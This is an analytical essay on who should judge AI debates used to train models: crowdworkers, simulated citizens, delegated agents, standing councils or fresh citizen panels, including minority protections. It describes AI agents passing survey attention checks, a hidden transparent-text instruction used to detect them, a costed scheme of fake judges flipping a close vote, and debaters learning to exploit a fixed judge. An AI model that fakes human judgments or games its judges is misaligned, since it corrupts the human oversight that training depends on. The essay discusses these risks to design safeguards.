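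Something like this seems to have happened in the comparison between Prolific and Ipsos. After weighting to the census, the two samples still differed significantly on 82 percent of the questions. Differences in age, sex, income, politics and experience with AI explained only about 4 percent of the gap in moral concern for AI.

### When the judge may be a machine

In 2025 Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, built an AI agent that answered surveys as an invented person and passed 99.8 percent of standard attention checks. 404 Media's *A Researcher Made an AI That Completely Breaks the Online Surveys* quotes the warning that researchers can no longer trust that survey answers come from real people.

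Westwood had shown what an agent could do, but not how many were doing it. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that passing one survey is much easier than maintaining a believable account on a website that tracks its members for months. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it. A study funded by Prolific flagged under 1 percent of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, and 16 percent of 400 from Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Westwood told Retraction Watch that nobody could verify this, because Prolific has not let outside researchers use its detector.

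The newest figures come from Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They first tried 12 tests on 211 people they watched in person, and kept the five that people almost never failed but AI agents often did. One test measured typing rhythm, and another hid an instruction in transparent text that only a machine would read. Of the people tested in person, 2.4 percent failed at least one of the five. The rate was 41 percent on Mechanical Turk, 20 percent on Qualtrics and 6 percent on Prolific, though the difference between Prolific and the in-person group could be chance. The tests also caught every autonomous agent that ran on an expanded version of Westwood's instructions.

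These tests may miss a person who takes the survey herself but asks a chatbot for help, which seems to be common. In a pilot study on Prolific by Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2026), described in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, 45 percent of participants tried to copy or paste text on a page with an open question. The paper also cites an experiment in which up to 24 percent of workers used a language model after researchers had asked them not to.

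Answers from AI are one more source of error in most surveys, but in an AI debate they defeat the purpose, because the judge is supposed to be the human check on the machines. A tired judge might paste the transcript into a chatbot, ask who won and click on that answer. If the chatbot runs on the same model as the debaters, the model is judging its own arguments. Other judges who do the same will get similar answers, and AI models tend to make the same mistakes. Because a vote is a single click and leaves no typing to examine, organisers should at least ask for a written reason and record how the judge types it.

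Deliberate fraud is a separate danger. An expert who knew all of Zhang's tests built an agent that the tests never caught. It cost $6.23 per survey to run, and Zhang and colleagues reasonably conclude that nobody would use it to earn a $1 fee. But somebody who wants to change a rule for millions of conversations would have a different motive. If 500 online judges split 260 to 240 for confidentiality, 21 extra fake votes would reverse the result, at a running cost of about $130. Getting 21 false accounts past the website's identity checks would be harder, though the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes Facebook posts in which people trade Mechanical Turk identities. Weighting increases the danger, since a fake judge who claims to have left school early would count eleven times.

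### What large sets of ratings show

Developers already train models on the ratings of online workers, and a few datasets record who the workers were. For PRISM (2024), Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues had 1,500 people born in 75 countries talk with 21 language models and rate the answers. The models' ranking depended on which region's raters the researchers counted, so a developer that samples only Americans is making a choice about values, even if unintentionally.

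*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), which uses PRISM data, notes that the participants were English-speaking crowdworkers and that only one African country was represented. It also warns that differences between groups may reflect what came to mind first, and might disappear if researchers asked about each preference directly.

Community Alignment (2025), a dataset from researchers at Meta and elsewhere, contains almost 200,000 comparisons by people in five countries. Before collecting it, the researchers surveyed 15,000 people and found that their preferences varied far more than the answers of 21 language models. Raters can't reveal a disagreement if all the answers they compare lean the same way, so the team prompted a model to write deliberately different ones.

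AI debates could have the same fault. Two copies of one model might argue for and against telling the boy's parents, yet both appeal only to his welfare. A judge who thinks parents have a right to know wouldn't hear that reason from either side. Datasets like these can help organisers notice such gaps and choose traits for quotas, but they can't supply verdicts on the tutor, because the raters were choosing among a chatbot's answers and hadn't heard two sides argue.

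### Imitating citizens

Pew Research Center notes that some companies now ask an AI what people would think instead of asking people. Jury learning (2022) was an early, more careful system of this kind. Mitchell Gordon and colleagues trained a model to predict whether each of many raters would judge an online comment toxic. The user chose the make-up of a jury, and the system drew matching raters and predicted their votes. Practitioners who tried it chose diverse juries, which changed 14 percent of the classifications.

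Jury learning requires a developer to say openly whose judgment counts. But it depends on many earlier judgments by real people on similar cases, and nobody has thousands of ratings of what a tutor owes a 15-year-old. A label on a comment also doesn't show how the person who gave it would respond to an argument.

Language models seem to offer a way round this, because they can play a character from a short description. *Adaptive political surveys and GPT-4* cites early successes, including one study in which a model reproduced the spread of answers in many subgroups. In the most impressive test, Joon Sung Park and colleagues (2024) gave a model transcripts of two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans instead of short descriptions. The model's answers to a standard survey matched each person's about 69 percent of the time. When the people retook the survey two weeks later, they matched their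 own earlier answers 81 percent of the time.

Simulated citizens built from demographics alone do worse. In a test on 60 American groups described in *Simulating Public Opinion*, telling a model to answer as a member of a group brought its answers only modestly closer to that group's real opinions. *Psychometric applications of generative artificial intelligence* reports that simulated answers also tend to vary too little. This is a serious fault if the panel's job is to show how divided people are.

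The errors are likely to be worst for minorities. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025) compared four models with 3,200 people across 16 demographic identities. The models made members of a group sound too much alike, and often described the group as outsiders imagine it. A language model learns from text about a group as well as text by its members, and usually can't distinguish the two. An overall accuracy score would hardly show the problem, because a simulation that got every member of a 3 percent minority wrong could still be right about 97 percent of the public.

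Simulated citizens don't make up for this by judging better. The AI judges that Rahman and colleagues modelled on their participants were more accurate about COVID-19 than the participants were, which is an advantage on a question of fact. But on the tutor question, a simulated father who reasons better than the real one and reaches a different verdict no longer represents him.

### Sending an agent instead

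Another approach is to give each person an AI agent that deliberates on their behalf. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website that does this. An agent interviews its user and keeps notes. It can then join discussions on its own, write the opinion it predicts the user would hold, propose statements for the whole group and rank everyone's proposals. The user can correct any of this later. At the time of the report, 159 agents had contributed 2,404 opinions to 140 discussions.

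Sending an agent is more respectful than simulation, since the people concerned have agreed to take part and can object. In the experiment by Anthis and colleagues, people rated this nearly as fair as taking part themselves.

But the agents' opinions were suspiciously alike. Opinions that agents wrote unprompted averaged 0.745 on a similarity measure where 1 means identical, compared with 0.649 for those they wrote after interviewing the user on the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 unprompted opinions began with the same four words. Longer notes about the user didn't make opinions more distinctive. Low and colleagues suspect that the model's own view of a topic influenced the opinions. But they had only 33 opinions from topic interviews, and similarity is only indirect evidence of the model's influence, since users of one website may really agree about a lot.

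Only 8 of the 91 people whose agents ran on the site ever revised one of their agent's opinions, even though the site emailed users every week with an action to review. The more likely reason seems to be that people who delegate a task to save time don't spend the time checking it, though the agents may have been nearly always right. When a user did correct an agent's notes, the opinions the agent had already given elsewhere did not change.

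Delegation also removes much of the reason for holding a debate. A parent might change her mind after hearing how often teenagers stop asking for help. Her agent can only guess whether she would, based mostly on what she thought beforehand.

### What a developer could use them for

Simulated citizens are good enough for a first check of the materials. Organisers can use them to find confusing sentences in the briefing and objections they hadn't thought of. Mistakes at this stage do little harm because people will read the materials next.

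Online workers are better suited to experiments, such as testing whether padding a speech with jargon changes votes. If a developer randomly assigns them to two versions of a debate, both groups are unrepresentative in the same way, so the difference between them is more trustworthy than the level of support in either. The effect could still differ among people who rarely go online.

Using online workers or simulated citizens to choose which questions go to a panel is riskier. A company with 1,000 possible rules and money for ten panels could ask online workers first and pick the questions that divide them. But Prolific's users are unusually secular and comfortable with AI, so they may agree on something that splits the public. A split among online workers or simulated citizens is a good reason to call a panel, but a company shouldn't rule one out just because they agree. It should reserve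 some panels for questions chosen at random or by petition.

A developer can't avoid using simulated judges in training, because the reward predictor that stands in for the panel is itself a simulated judge. The predictor should learn from the verdicts of panels drawn by lot, and the developer should keep testing it against new panels, because the debaters will be learning to exploit its mistakes. The developer should publish the predictor's overall error and its error for each group large enough to measure.

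Neither online workers nor simulated citizens should settle a binding rule. Someone who disagrees with the verdict of a panel drawn by lot can at least know that people like them had a chance to serve, and that those who served listened to both sides. If a company used a simulation instead, nobody listened. An online vote is better, but the company couldn't show that the voters resembled the public, or that they were all human.

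If a full panel costs too much, the company could instead recruit people at random and have them take part online. Gallup and other pollsters run surveys this way, and Pew's figures suggest that it roughly halves the error. Panel members could watch the tutor debate on a supervised video call and question the debaters, which would make it much harder for members to hand the job to a chatbot.

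## Should each debate have a new panel, or should a standing council judge many?

Training a model takes thousands of debates. If a debate takes 11 minutes to read and judge, and 12 people judge each one, judging 10,000 debates takes 22,000 person-hours. A citizens' assembly of 100 people who meet for 60 hours supplies 6,000 person-hours, enough for about 2,700 debates if its members did nothing else.

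### What 22,000 hours would cost

In 2018 the parliament of Ostbelgien, the German-speaking part of Belgium, asked G1000, a Belgian group that promotes citizen deliberation, to design a permanent system of citizens' assemblies. G1000's *Proposal for a model of permanent citizen involvement in the policy-making* (2018) includes an unusually detailed budget, in which an assembly of 25 people meeting for four days would cost about €28,000 if each received €100 a day. At seven hours a day, that is €40 per person-hour. At that rate, judging 10,000 debates would cost about €880,000 and take 31 such assemblies.

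That price is low because it assumes a free venue and leaves out the salary of whoever runs the lottery. At the other extreme, France's climate convention had a budget of about €5.4 million. Its 150 members met for seven three-day sessions, which also comes to roughly 22,000 hours.

G1000 also priced a standing council of 24. A member's day at its routine meetings would cost €156, compared with €281 for an assembly member's day. Most of the difference is the facilitator's fee, which the council would pay only for its yearly agenda-setting weekend. People who read debates and vote in silence don't need a facilitator, and without one the assembly's figure falls to €181. Apart from recruitment, keeping the same people would therefore save only about €25 per member per day.

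A standing council of 24 members couldn't handle the volume. To supply 22,000 hours in a year, each member would have to judge debates on 131 days. Few parents with full-time jobs could accept such a seat.

### Showing judges less of each debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, ask how little of a debate a judge can read and still decide it correctly. Their main technique is cross-examination. One debater, Alice, writes out every step of a calculation. The other, Bob, either accepts it or points to a single step that he says is wrong. The judge reads where Bob is pointing, then checks Alice's result for that step against the two earlier values it depends on. Picking out one step among *m* takes log₂ *m* bits, and the check takes three more:

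bits the judge reads ≤ log₂(*m*) + 3

The judge therefore needs to read about 23 bits for a calculation of a million steps. She can't do much better. By reading *b* bits, she can take account of at most 2^*b* different places, so if the answer depends on every bit of a million-bit input, she needs to read about 20. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that reading a logarithmic number of bits is enough for every problem that debate can efficiently settle.

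The proof assumes debaters of unlimited ability. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether real language models behave this way, and what happens when the judge also has to consult human values. The second question matters more for the tutor, because we can check whether a step in a calculation follows from the previous ones, but we can't check in the same way whether a one-in-twenty chance of serious harm justifies breaking a boy's confidence.

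*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) models human judgment mathematically as an "oracle" that gives a fixed answer, 0 or 1, to every question and that debaters should consult as seldom as possible. Citizen panels are less consistent, since one might split 58 to 42 and the next 49 to 51. A judge who sees only the weakest step of an argument may also reject a conclusion that she would have accepted after seeing the whole case.

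Cross-examination is still promising for the factual parts of a debate. If it cut the average judging time from 11 minutes to 2, 10,000 debates would need 4,000 person-hours, which one large assembly could supply.

### Standing bodies in Ostbelgien, Paris and Brussels

| Body | Members | Length of service | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ostbelgien's Citizens' Council | 24 former assembly members, chosen by lot | 18 months under the original rules | Chooses topics and follows up recommendations |
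| Ostbelgien's assemblies | 25 to 50 residents, chosen by lot | One topic | Write recommendations for parliament |
| Paris Citizens' Assembly | 100 residents, chosen by lot | About a year | Proposes measures, can review past policies and sets the theme of the participatory budget |
| Brussels climate assembly | 100 residents, chosen by lot | Three to six months | Writes climate recommendations |

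Ostbelgien's parliament voted unanimously in February 2019 to create its system of citizen deliberation. A standing council picks the questions and a new assembly answers each one, because G1000 had advised that the people who set the agenda should not also decide the content. *Institutionalising Citizen Deliberation in Parliament* (Niessen and Reuchamps, 2020) describes the rules. An assembly aims for consensus and otherwise needs a four-fifths majority. Parliament can reject a recommendation but must give its reasons, and it meets the assembly's members in public three times, the last a year after the second.

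According to *Citizens' Dialogue in East Belgium with impact*, parliament adopted 41 recommendations from the first four assemblies, in whole or in modified form. That count probably overstates the assemblies' influence, because early recommendations often asked for things that already existed to some degree (Velghe, Bottin and colleagues, *The Ostbelgien Model*, 2025). The ban on smartphones in schools is clearer evidence of influence. Carnegie UK's *The Ostbelgien Model* (2026) traces it to an assembly that proposed a partial ban in 2022 and a later group that argued for the total ban in force since 2025. Most of the evaluation comes from a team that includes two of the system's designers, so it warrants some caution.

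The original rules allowed up to three assemblies a year, but staff and council members couldn't follow up so many recommendations at once, so the law now provides for five in each parliamentary term. About 30 people joined the eighth assembly in September 2026, according to *Achte Bürgerversammlung startet*, a report by the regional broadcaster BRF. They met five times and produced 13 recommendations on land use (BRF's *13 Empfehlungen* describes the November handover). A well-run permanent institution thus handles roughly one question a year, though a panel that only has to judge a debate should be much faster than one that writes policy.

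Paris voted in October 2021 to set up a process similar to Ostbelgien's. According to Bertelsmann Stiftung's *The Ostbelgien Model*, the Paris process can also evaluate past policies. In 2024 the city council adopted a bill on homelessness that the Paris assembly had written. The assembly's members serve long terms and have a say over content, a combination that Ostbelgien avoids.

Brussels began convening a climate assembly in groups of 100 people in 2023 and put it into law in March 2024. Only the regional government can convene it. El Herfi, Kies and Paulis (2025), in *Can Citizen Participation Be Institutionalised?*, found that the assembly was still not fully established and that the 2024 elections had put its future in doubt. An AI company's panels would be even more vulnerable, because a new chief executive could quickly cancel them. The company should pay an independent body several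 years in advance to run them.

### Bouricius's separate bodies

Bouricius, the former Vermont legislator, divides the work further in *Democracy Through Multi-Body Sortition* (2013). An agenda council chosen by lot would pick the topics for new laws. Groups of volunteers would draft proposals, and a review panel chosen by lot would spend a long time working them into a bill. A policy jury of several hundred, drawn for that bill alone, would hear the case for and against it and vote by secret ballot without debating. Two further councils would set the rules and supervise the staff.

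The jobs are split because they need different people. Drafting benefits from patience and experience, and few people can spare the time for it. A final vote needs an accurate sample of the public, which is easier to get if the service lasts only a few days. People who have spent a year on a bill also tend to become attached to it, so somebody else should decide whether it passes.

In the tutor example, an agenda council would choose the question about cannabis. A review panel would turn proposals from parents, teachers and the debaters into two complete rules. A new panel would then hear one AI argue for each rule. The review panel is the weak point, because it would decide which two rules the new panel could choose between and would sit long enough for lobbyists to get to know its members. Letting the new panel reject both rules and send the question back would limit the review panel's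 power.

### What changes when the same people keep judging

Experience is the best argument for a standing council. G1000 wanted council members to have sat on an assembly so that they wouldn't have to rely on others to explain how one works. Velghe and colleagues add that taking part once often doesn't give people enough confidence to take charge. Judges of AI debates might also need dozens of debates before they stop mistaking length for thoroughness. Athens got some of this benefit by letting men from a yearly pool hear many cases.

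Consistency is a more doubtful advantage of a standing council. If the informed public would split 55 to 45, two separate panels of 101 will reach opposite verdicts about 27 percent of the time, and a tutor trained on both would get contradictory lessons. A standing council would contradict itself less. But a random council of 25 has a 31 percent chance of siding with the minority on such a question, and it would make the same mistake in every similar case until its membership changed. New panels would make at least as many mistakes, but these would partly cancel out in training.

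Council members also become less like the people they were drawn from. G1000 warned that long terms would leave them "too socialized in their role", much like elected politicians. It proposed one-year terms, but parliament chose 18 months. Members are also self-selected. When organisers first invited 1,000 people in Ostbelgien, 115 accepted, which is a good response, but later councils consist of people who volunteered again after serving on an assembly.

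Lobbyists can also reach a standing body more easily. G1000 suggested that any topic with 100 supporters should go to the council, and that organisers should stop counting at 100 so that proposals didn't become popularity contests. Parliament later dropped the threshold because proposals rarely met it. According to BRF's *Bürgerrat Ostbelgien sucht neue Themen für Bürgerversammlung 2027*, residents can now vote on topics, and the council takes the totals into account. An organised group could exploit this by voting together for its preferred topic.

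Parliament, which hosts the council, has also put pressure on it. At least one of the council's topics must now come from parliament's governing board, although the journalist Pesch reports that the council may choose among three suggestions. Velghe and colleagues see some benefit in this but want observers to watch how much of the agenda parliament takes over. An AI company might make a similar, reasonable-sounding request to suggest topics and use it to keep awkward questions off the list.

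The remaining danger, which is specific to AI, is that debaters trained on the verdicts of 24 people will learn what works on those 24, even if nobody tells them the judges' names. Several members might respond strongly to stories about betrayed teenagers, for example, or tend to side with whoever quotes the law. Training rewards a debater for exploiting these habits, whether or not it represents them explicitly. Replacing a third of the council every six months helps only a little, because 16 of the 24 judges remain after each change.

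Nobody seems to have measured this effect with human judges, but Kenton and colleagues' solver learned to exploit a fixed AI judge when there was no critic. A developer could test for the effect by showing the same debates to the council and to newcomers. If one style of argument wins far more often in front of the council than in front of the newcomers, the debaters have probably adapted to the council's members.

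### How several panels can represent small groups

A series of panels can include people whom a single panel would miss. *Temporal Panel Selection in Ongoing Citizens' Assemblies* (Kalaycı and Micha, 2026) gives the example of a population split into four groups, which make up a half, a quarter, an eighth and an eighth of the whole. On a panel of four, the largest group deserves two seats and the next largest deserves one. The two smallest groups each deserve half a seat, but only one of them can have the last seat. With two panels, each of them can have it once.

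In general, a group deserves a seat on a panel of *k* people if it makes up at least 1/*k* of the population. To deserve one seat across *t* panels, it needs to make up only 1/(*k* × *t*). With panels of 100, a group that is 0.4 percent of the public has no claim to a seat on the first panel, but it should have had a member by the third and a total of four by the tenth.

One of Kalaycı and Micha's methods fills ten panels of 100 by drawing 1,000 people, with everyone in the population equally likely to be chosen. It sorts them into 100 clusters of ten similar people, then randomly assigns one person from each cluster to each panel. Each panel gets a similar mix of people, and together the ten panels represent much smaller groups than a single panel can.

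The guarantees are approximate. Kalaycı and Micha treat differences between people as distances. In the worst case, a group's representative on a single panel could be up to 26 times as far from the nearest group member as the group's two most different members are from each other. For all the panels combined, the limit is six times. If the combined membership so far must also be fair after every panel, the proven bound for each single panel roughly quadruples with each panel added. Kalaycı and Micha found a fixed bound for the membership so far only by giving up the guarantee for individual panels. Real lotteries will usually do better than these limits, but organisers would also have to agree on how to measure similarity and find people willing to serve.

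This suits AI training better than it suits most politics. A model that learns from ten panels learns from all 1,000 members, so a viewpoint that appears on only three panels still has some influence on the model. It helps much less when a panel must set a single binding rule, because the one person from a small group may be on a different panel when the question that concerns her comes up. Drawing every panel in advance also gives lobbyists more time to reach the members, so organisers should keep the names secret.

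### Leading cases, a model and an audit

A developer can combine these ideas by reserving fresh panels for a small number of leading cases, much as appeal courts settle questions that lower courts then follow. On G1000's prices, a year might look like this:

| Layer | Who does it | Work in a year | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda | A rotating council of 24 former panellists | Chooses the cases and checks what the company does with them | €44,000 |
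| Leading cases | Five new panels of 100, each meeting for four days | 20 debates, one a day | €562,000 |
| Audit | New judges chosen by lot, 12 to a debate | Four samples of 200 debates | €71,000 |

The layered design would cost about €680,000, before salaries and postage. That isn't much less than the €880,000 it would cost for people to judge 10,000 debates. But for a million debates, human judging would cost €88 million, while the layered design would need only a somewhat larger audit.

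Each panel hears four cases because recruiting a new panel for every case would be wasteful. At British response rates, hearing 20 cases with a new panel of 100 people for each would take about 540,000 invitation letters, compared with about 135,000 for five panels. Organisers should give closely related questions to different panels, so that one unlucky draw doesn't decide every question in an area.

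A model then judges the remaining debates. Twenty verdicts are far too few to train it from scratch, so it would have to be capable already and treat the verdicts as precedents. It would need the panellists' reasons and their votes on several variations of each case. For each new debate, it would predict how a panel's votes would split. Like any simulated judge, it will make mistakes, and the debaters will learn to find them.

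An independent body runs the audit to find those mistakes. After each round of training, it draws 200 debates at random and shows them to people who have never judged before. The auditors should compare the predicted and actual vote shares, rather than just the winners. Where the model predicted 60 percent support for a side, about 60 percent of the judges' votes should go to that side.

Random samples can miss a rare trick. If the debaters have found one that works in 1 percent of debates, a sample of 200 has a 13 percent chance of containing no example, and will typically contain only two. The auditors should therefore also check debates where one side has suddenly started winning more often or arguing in a new way. If they find a trick, the company should throw out the affected rewards and retrain the judge before continuing. If they find a kind of question that no precedent covers, the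 agenda council can make it a leading case.

Later panels must be able to overturn earlier ones, since public opinion changes and some verdicts will have resulted from an unlucky draw of panelists. But the company should have no say in when a case is reopened. If the informed public would split 55 to 45 and a bare majority of a 101-person panel decides, a company that dislikes the result and keeps drawing new panels has an even chance of getting the verdict it wants within four tries.

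## How can small minorities be protected when a representative panel decides?

Drawing new panels can correct an unlucky verdict, but it does little for a group too small to win a vote on any representative panel. Suppose 2 percent of the public belong to a strict religious community that shuns anyone who uses drugs. A message from the tutor about cannabis would lead to an argument in most families, but a boy from this community might lose his home and all his friends.

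A panel could fail him in three ways. If nobody from the community is on it, the danger may never come up. If one member is on it, she may hardly get a chance to speak. Or the other panellists may hear her out, sympathise, and still vote for telling parents because they think it is better for most children. Losing a vote is harder to accept for people who have far more at stake than the majority, since their votes count no more than anyone else's.

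### Missing from the panel

If a group makes up a share *p* of the population and organisers draw *n* people at random, then

P(at least one member on the panel) = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

| Group's share of the population | Panel of 6 | Panel of 12 | Panel of 25 | Panel of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 47% | 72% | 93% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 26% | 46% | 72% | 99% |
| 2% | 11% | 22% | 40% | 87% |
| 1% | 6% | 11% | 22% | 63% |

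On a 100-seat panel, the religious community gets two seats on average, but 13 percent of panels will have no member from it. If a developer trains the tutor with five judges per debate, about 90 percent of debates will have no judge from the community.

A quota can guarantee the two seats, but only if the organisers have thought of the group. *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (2020) points out that quotas for women and for young people don't guarantee young women their share of seats. Kalaycı and Micha note that six traits with three values each already produce over 700 groups, so covering every combination isn't practical. Successive panels can seat small groups over time, but perhaps too late for a rule already in force.

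Criminal trials in Florida suggest that absence can change verdicts. Anwar, Bayer and Hjalmarsson (2010), in *The Impact of Jury Race in Criminal Trials*, compared juries drawn from all-white pools with juries from pools that had at least one black member. Who turned up on a given day was largely a matter of chance, so differences between the cases are an unlikely explanation for the results. ABA Journal's *Juries Pulled from All-White Jury Pools Convict Black Defendants More Often* gives the conviction rates for the more than 700 trials:

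| Jury pool | Black defendants convicted | White defendants convicted |
|---|---|---|
| All white | 81% | 66% |
| At least one black member | 71% | 73% |

A black person in the pool could affect the jury even without serving on it. Lawyers may have used some of their strikes (the right to reject a juror without giving a reason) on black members of the pool, leaving fewer for other people with similar attitudes.

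This explanation wouldn't apply to the tutor panel, because nobody strikes members of a citizen panel. The study still shows that a verdict can depend on who was available to serve, though not that one seat is enough to protect a group. *Adversarial Selection* (Cohen, Klement and colleagues, 2026) cites research on American federal jury pools, which typically lack only a few of the minority members they should have. That shortage is often enough to determine whether a pool has any. A tutor panel could have the same problem if the religious community tends to ignore letters about AI.

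### Present but unheard

Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker (2012), in *Gender Inequality in Deliberative Participation*, measured who talks when a group makes a decision. They randomly assigned 470 people to 94 groups of five, with zero to five women in each. Each group discussed how to share out money its members would earn later, then chose a rule by secret ballot. Some groups decided by majority and the others had to be unanimous. If all five members had talked equally, each would have done 20 percent of the talking.

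| Women in the group | Majority rule: each woman | Majority rule: each man | Unanimity: each woman | Unanimity: each man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.0% | 21.8% | 17.9% | 20.5% |
| 2 | 16.6% | 22.2% | 17.6% | 21.6% |
| 3 | 16.3% | 25.5% | 17.3% | 24.0% |
| 4 | 20.4% | 18.3% | 17.8% | 28.9% |

Under majority rule, a lone woman spoke for about 60 percent as long as each man. Under unanimity she spoke for nearly as long as they did, probably because the men needed her vote. But unanimity also helped a lone man, who talked far more than any of the four women with him.

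After the discussion, each member named the most influential person in the group. Those who had talked more got more votes, and nearly 70 percent of women got none. In a related study, *Gender Inequality in Deliberation*, Mendelberg, Karpowitz and Oliphant found that when women were outnumbered under majority rule, the interruptions they faced while speaking were negative on balance. These women then seemed less influential, both to themselves and to others.

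The experiment had no moderators and only white participants, so we can't infer from it how a member of a small religious minority would fare in a well-moderated group. She might do worse than the only woman in a group if the others find her beliefs strange, or better if they are curious about them.

The panel should not have to agree unanimously. Karpowitz and colleagues acknowledge that a unanimity rule may also press minorities to give in at the end, as it did in the AI juries run by Carro and colleagues. Moderators can provide some of the rule's benefit without that pressure by making sure that everyone speaks early. Organisers should also seat the community's two members together if the two want this, because they have only a 9 percent chance of sharing a table when 100 people are placed at ten tables at random.

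### More seats than their share

Organisers can give a small group extra seats, which is called oversampling. With 15 of 100 seats instead of two, the group could speak at every table, and its members would be less likely to all hold the same view.

The extra votes are harder to justify. Suppose 90 percent of the community want the tutor to keep the boy's confidence, and 48 percent of everyone else do. Then 48.8 percent of the whole public favour confidentiality, so a proportional panel would narrowly favour telling the parents. Giving the community 15 seats raises support for confidentiality on the panel to about 54 percent and reverses the verdict. Whoever decides which groups get extra seats can therefore decide a close question, and parents who lose can reasonably complain that their votes counted for less.

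The usual answer is to reweight the votes, as pollsters do. Each of the 15 would count as 0.13 of a vote and each of the other 85 as 1.15. The panel would be about as precise as an ordinary random sample of 88, which is a small loss. But the community would be back to 2 percent of the vote, so reweighting removes any protection against being outvoted. It is also awkward to tell a panellist that her vote counts for less than an eighth of another member's. Oversampling with reweighting is still worthwhile because it helps the community get heard, and organisers could avoid the insult by letting the extra members speak but not vote.

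### Talking separately first

In enclave deliberation, members of a group with less power in society discuss a question among themselves before they join everyone else. They can compare experiences, put their worries into words and decide what the others most need to know. In the experiment by Karpowitz and colleagues, the average woman talked longer in all-women groups than in mixed groups where women were the majority. Men gained no clear benefit from all-male groups.

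Two panellists from a minority community are too few for an enclave, a separate discussion among its members, so the organisers would have to invite others who volunteered for the panel but were not selected. If 1,600 people volunteered, and a community making up 2% of the population responded at the average rate, about 32 of the volunteers would belong to it. A dozen of them could meet the two panellists for an evening and help write a page for the whole panel to read before the debate.

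Like-minded people who talk only to each other may become more extreme, although Finnish experiments suggest that good discussion rules limit this. A worse danger in a strict community is that the separate meeting silences the people it should protect. Parents and elders there may want to know about drug use more than other families do. A 17-year-old who is afraid of them is unlikely to say so in front of them, and the page that reaches the panel might ask for disclosure on behalf of the whole community. Organisers should therefore also collect anonymous written statements and pass on any disagreements.

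### Supermajorities

Requiring more than a bare majority protects large minorities. If a rule needs two thirds of a panel of 100, any 34 members can block it, and at 80 percent, any 21 can. A minority of two could block a rule only if it needed 99 votes, but that threshold would also let any two members with unreasonable objections block it.

Supermajority rules also favour whatever happens when a proposal fails, and the tutor question has no neutral default. If telling parents requires 67 votes and silence is the default, the organisers have chosen a rule that strongly favours silence.

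The same approval score can also hide very different kinds of opposition, as Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) point out in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* A rule that 20 percent of panellists reject might mildly annoy people scattered across the panel, or it might be close to the worst possible outcome for one close-knit group. The paper proves that, under a few basic fairness conditions, an approval threshold is the only way to judge each option independently of the others. To take account of how badly a group would be hurt, we therefore have to ask what it would have preferred instead.

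### Vetoes

The philosopher Iris Marion Young argued in 1989 that oppressed groups should be able to veto policies that affect them directly. For example, women could veto policies on reproductive rights. A veto is the most direct protection against being outvoted. But on the tutor question, a veto for the religious community would impose its choice on the other 98 percent, and parents and teenagers in that community might disagree about what to choose. Other groups would also ask for vetoes, and the tutor would have no rule to follow if one group vetoed telling and another vetoed staying silent.

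Mathematicians have studied a milder version that names no groups in advance. Under Hervé Moulin's proportional veto, any set of people can rule out a share of the options roughly equal to its share of the votes. Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, want to use it to choose among statements written by AI. A group that makes up a fraction *s* of the panel blocks an option if

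share of all options that every member prefers to it > 1 − *s*

Suppose the panel chooses among 100 draft rules for the tutor. Thirty panellists who rank the drafts alike can rule out the 29 they like least. Ten can rule out nine, and the two members of the community can rule out one. With only two options, a group needs more than half the votes to block either, so minorities have no veto in an ordinary debate between "tell" and "don't tell".

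In an example from Chooi and colleagues, an AI writes 99 neutral statements and one that insults a minority, and a slight majority prefers the insulting one. If voters see the neutral statements as interchangeable, the voting rule in Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine could choose the insulting statement. With a proportional veto, even a group of 2 percent could block it.

The veto's strength depends on who writes the options. If three of the 100 drafts call for an automatic message to parents, the community can block only one of them. A company that wanted such a rule could include several versions, so that blocking one would leave the others available. Chooi and colleagues acknowledge that the source of the options must be broadly acceptable to the voters.

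Vetoes can also block too much. Dong and colleagues describe a case in which nearly everyone accepts nearly every option, yet Moulin's vetoes eliminate all but one that nobody accepts. They therefore let a person help block an option only if that person finds it unacceptable. They also propose a compromise in which a group's blocking power depends on how many other people accept the option. *Regularizing the Veto Core* (2026) has a similar aim and uses an adjustable number to balance majority power against minority protection. Such compromises are sensible for a group of 20 or 30 percent, but they further weaken the already tiny veto of a group of 2 percent.

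### Limits set before the panel meets

A group too small to win votes may do better if some outcomes are never put to a vote. Before the panel meets, an independent body could rule that the tutor may not send a message when it has reason to think a student would face violence or lose his home as a result. The panel would then choose among the remaining rules. Dong and colleagues design their methods for this kind of pre-selection, in which society excludes indefensible options before making the final choice.

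One objection is that the panel was supposed to decide which rights a teenager has. If the independent body decides that 15-year-olds have a right to confidentiality, there is nothing left to debate. A company could also use a long list of untouchable principles to keep inconvenient questions away from a panel. The list should therefore be short, cover only severe harms, and be published before anyone knows which case will come up.

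Limits also depend on the people who interpret them. In *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), the US Supreme Court sharply curtailed the use of the Voting Rights Act to protect minority representation, as *The New Mathematics of Democracy* explains. It did so even though the protection had been law for decades and no local majority could vote it away. A company could weaken a promise to its users much more easily, so the independent body should have to approve any change to that promise.

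### Statements in proportion

A panel that gives advice can issue several statements instead of one. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that uses a language model to turn many people's opinions into a short list of statements that represents them in proportion. With 100 people and five statements, each statement represents 20 people. The model writes a statement that 20 people would rate as highly as possible, the method assigns it to the 20 who like it most, and the process repeats with the other 80.

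If the model does this perfectly, the method gives a guarantee to any group of at least *n*/*k* people, where *n* is the number of people and *k* the number of statements. If everyone in the group would rate some possible statement at a certain level or higher, at least one of them is assigned a statement she rates at that level or higher. For example, if 20 panellists form such a group and would all call some possible statement about the boy's privacy "excellent", at least one of them is assigned a statement she considers excellent. The guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because the other 19 may be assigned statements they rate lower.

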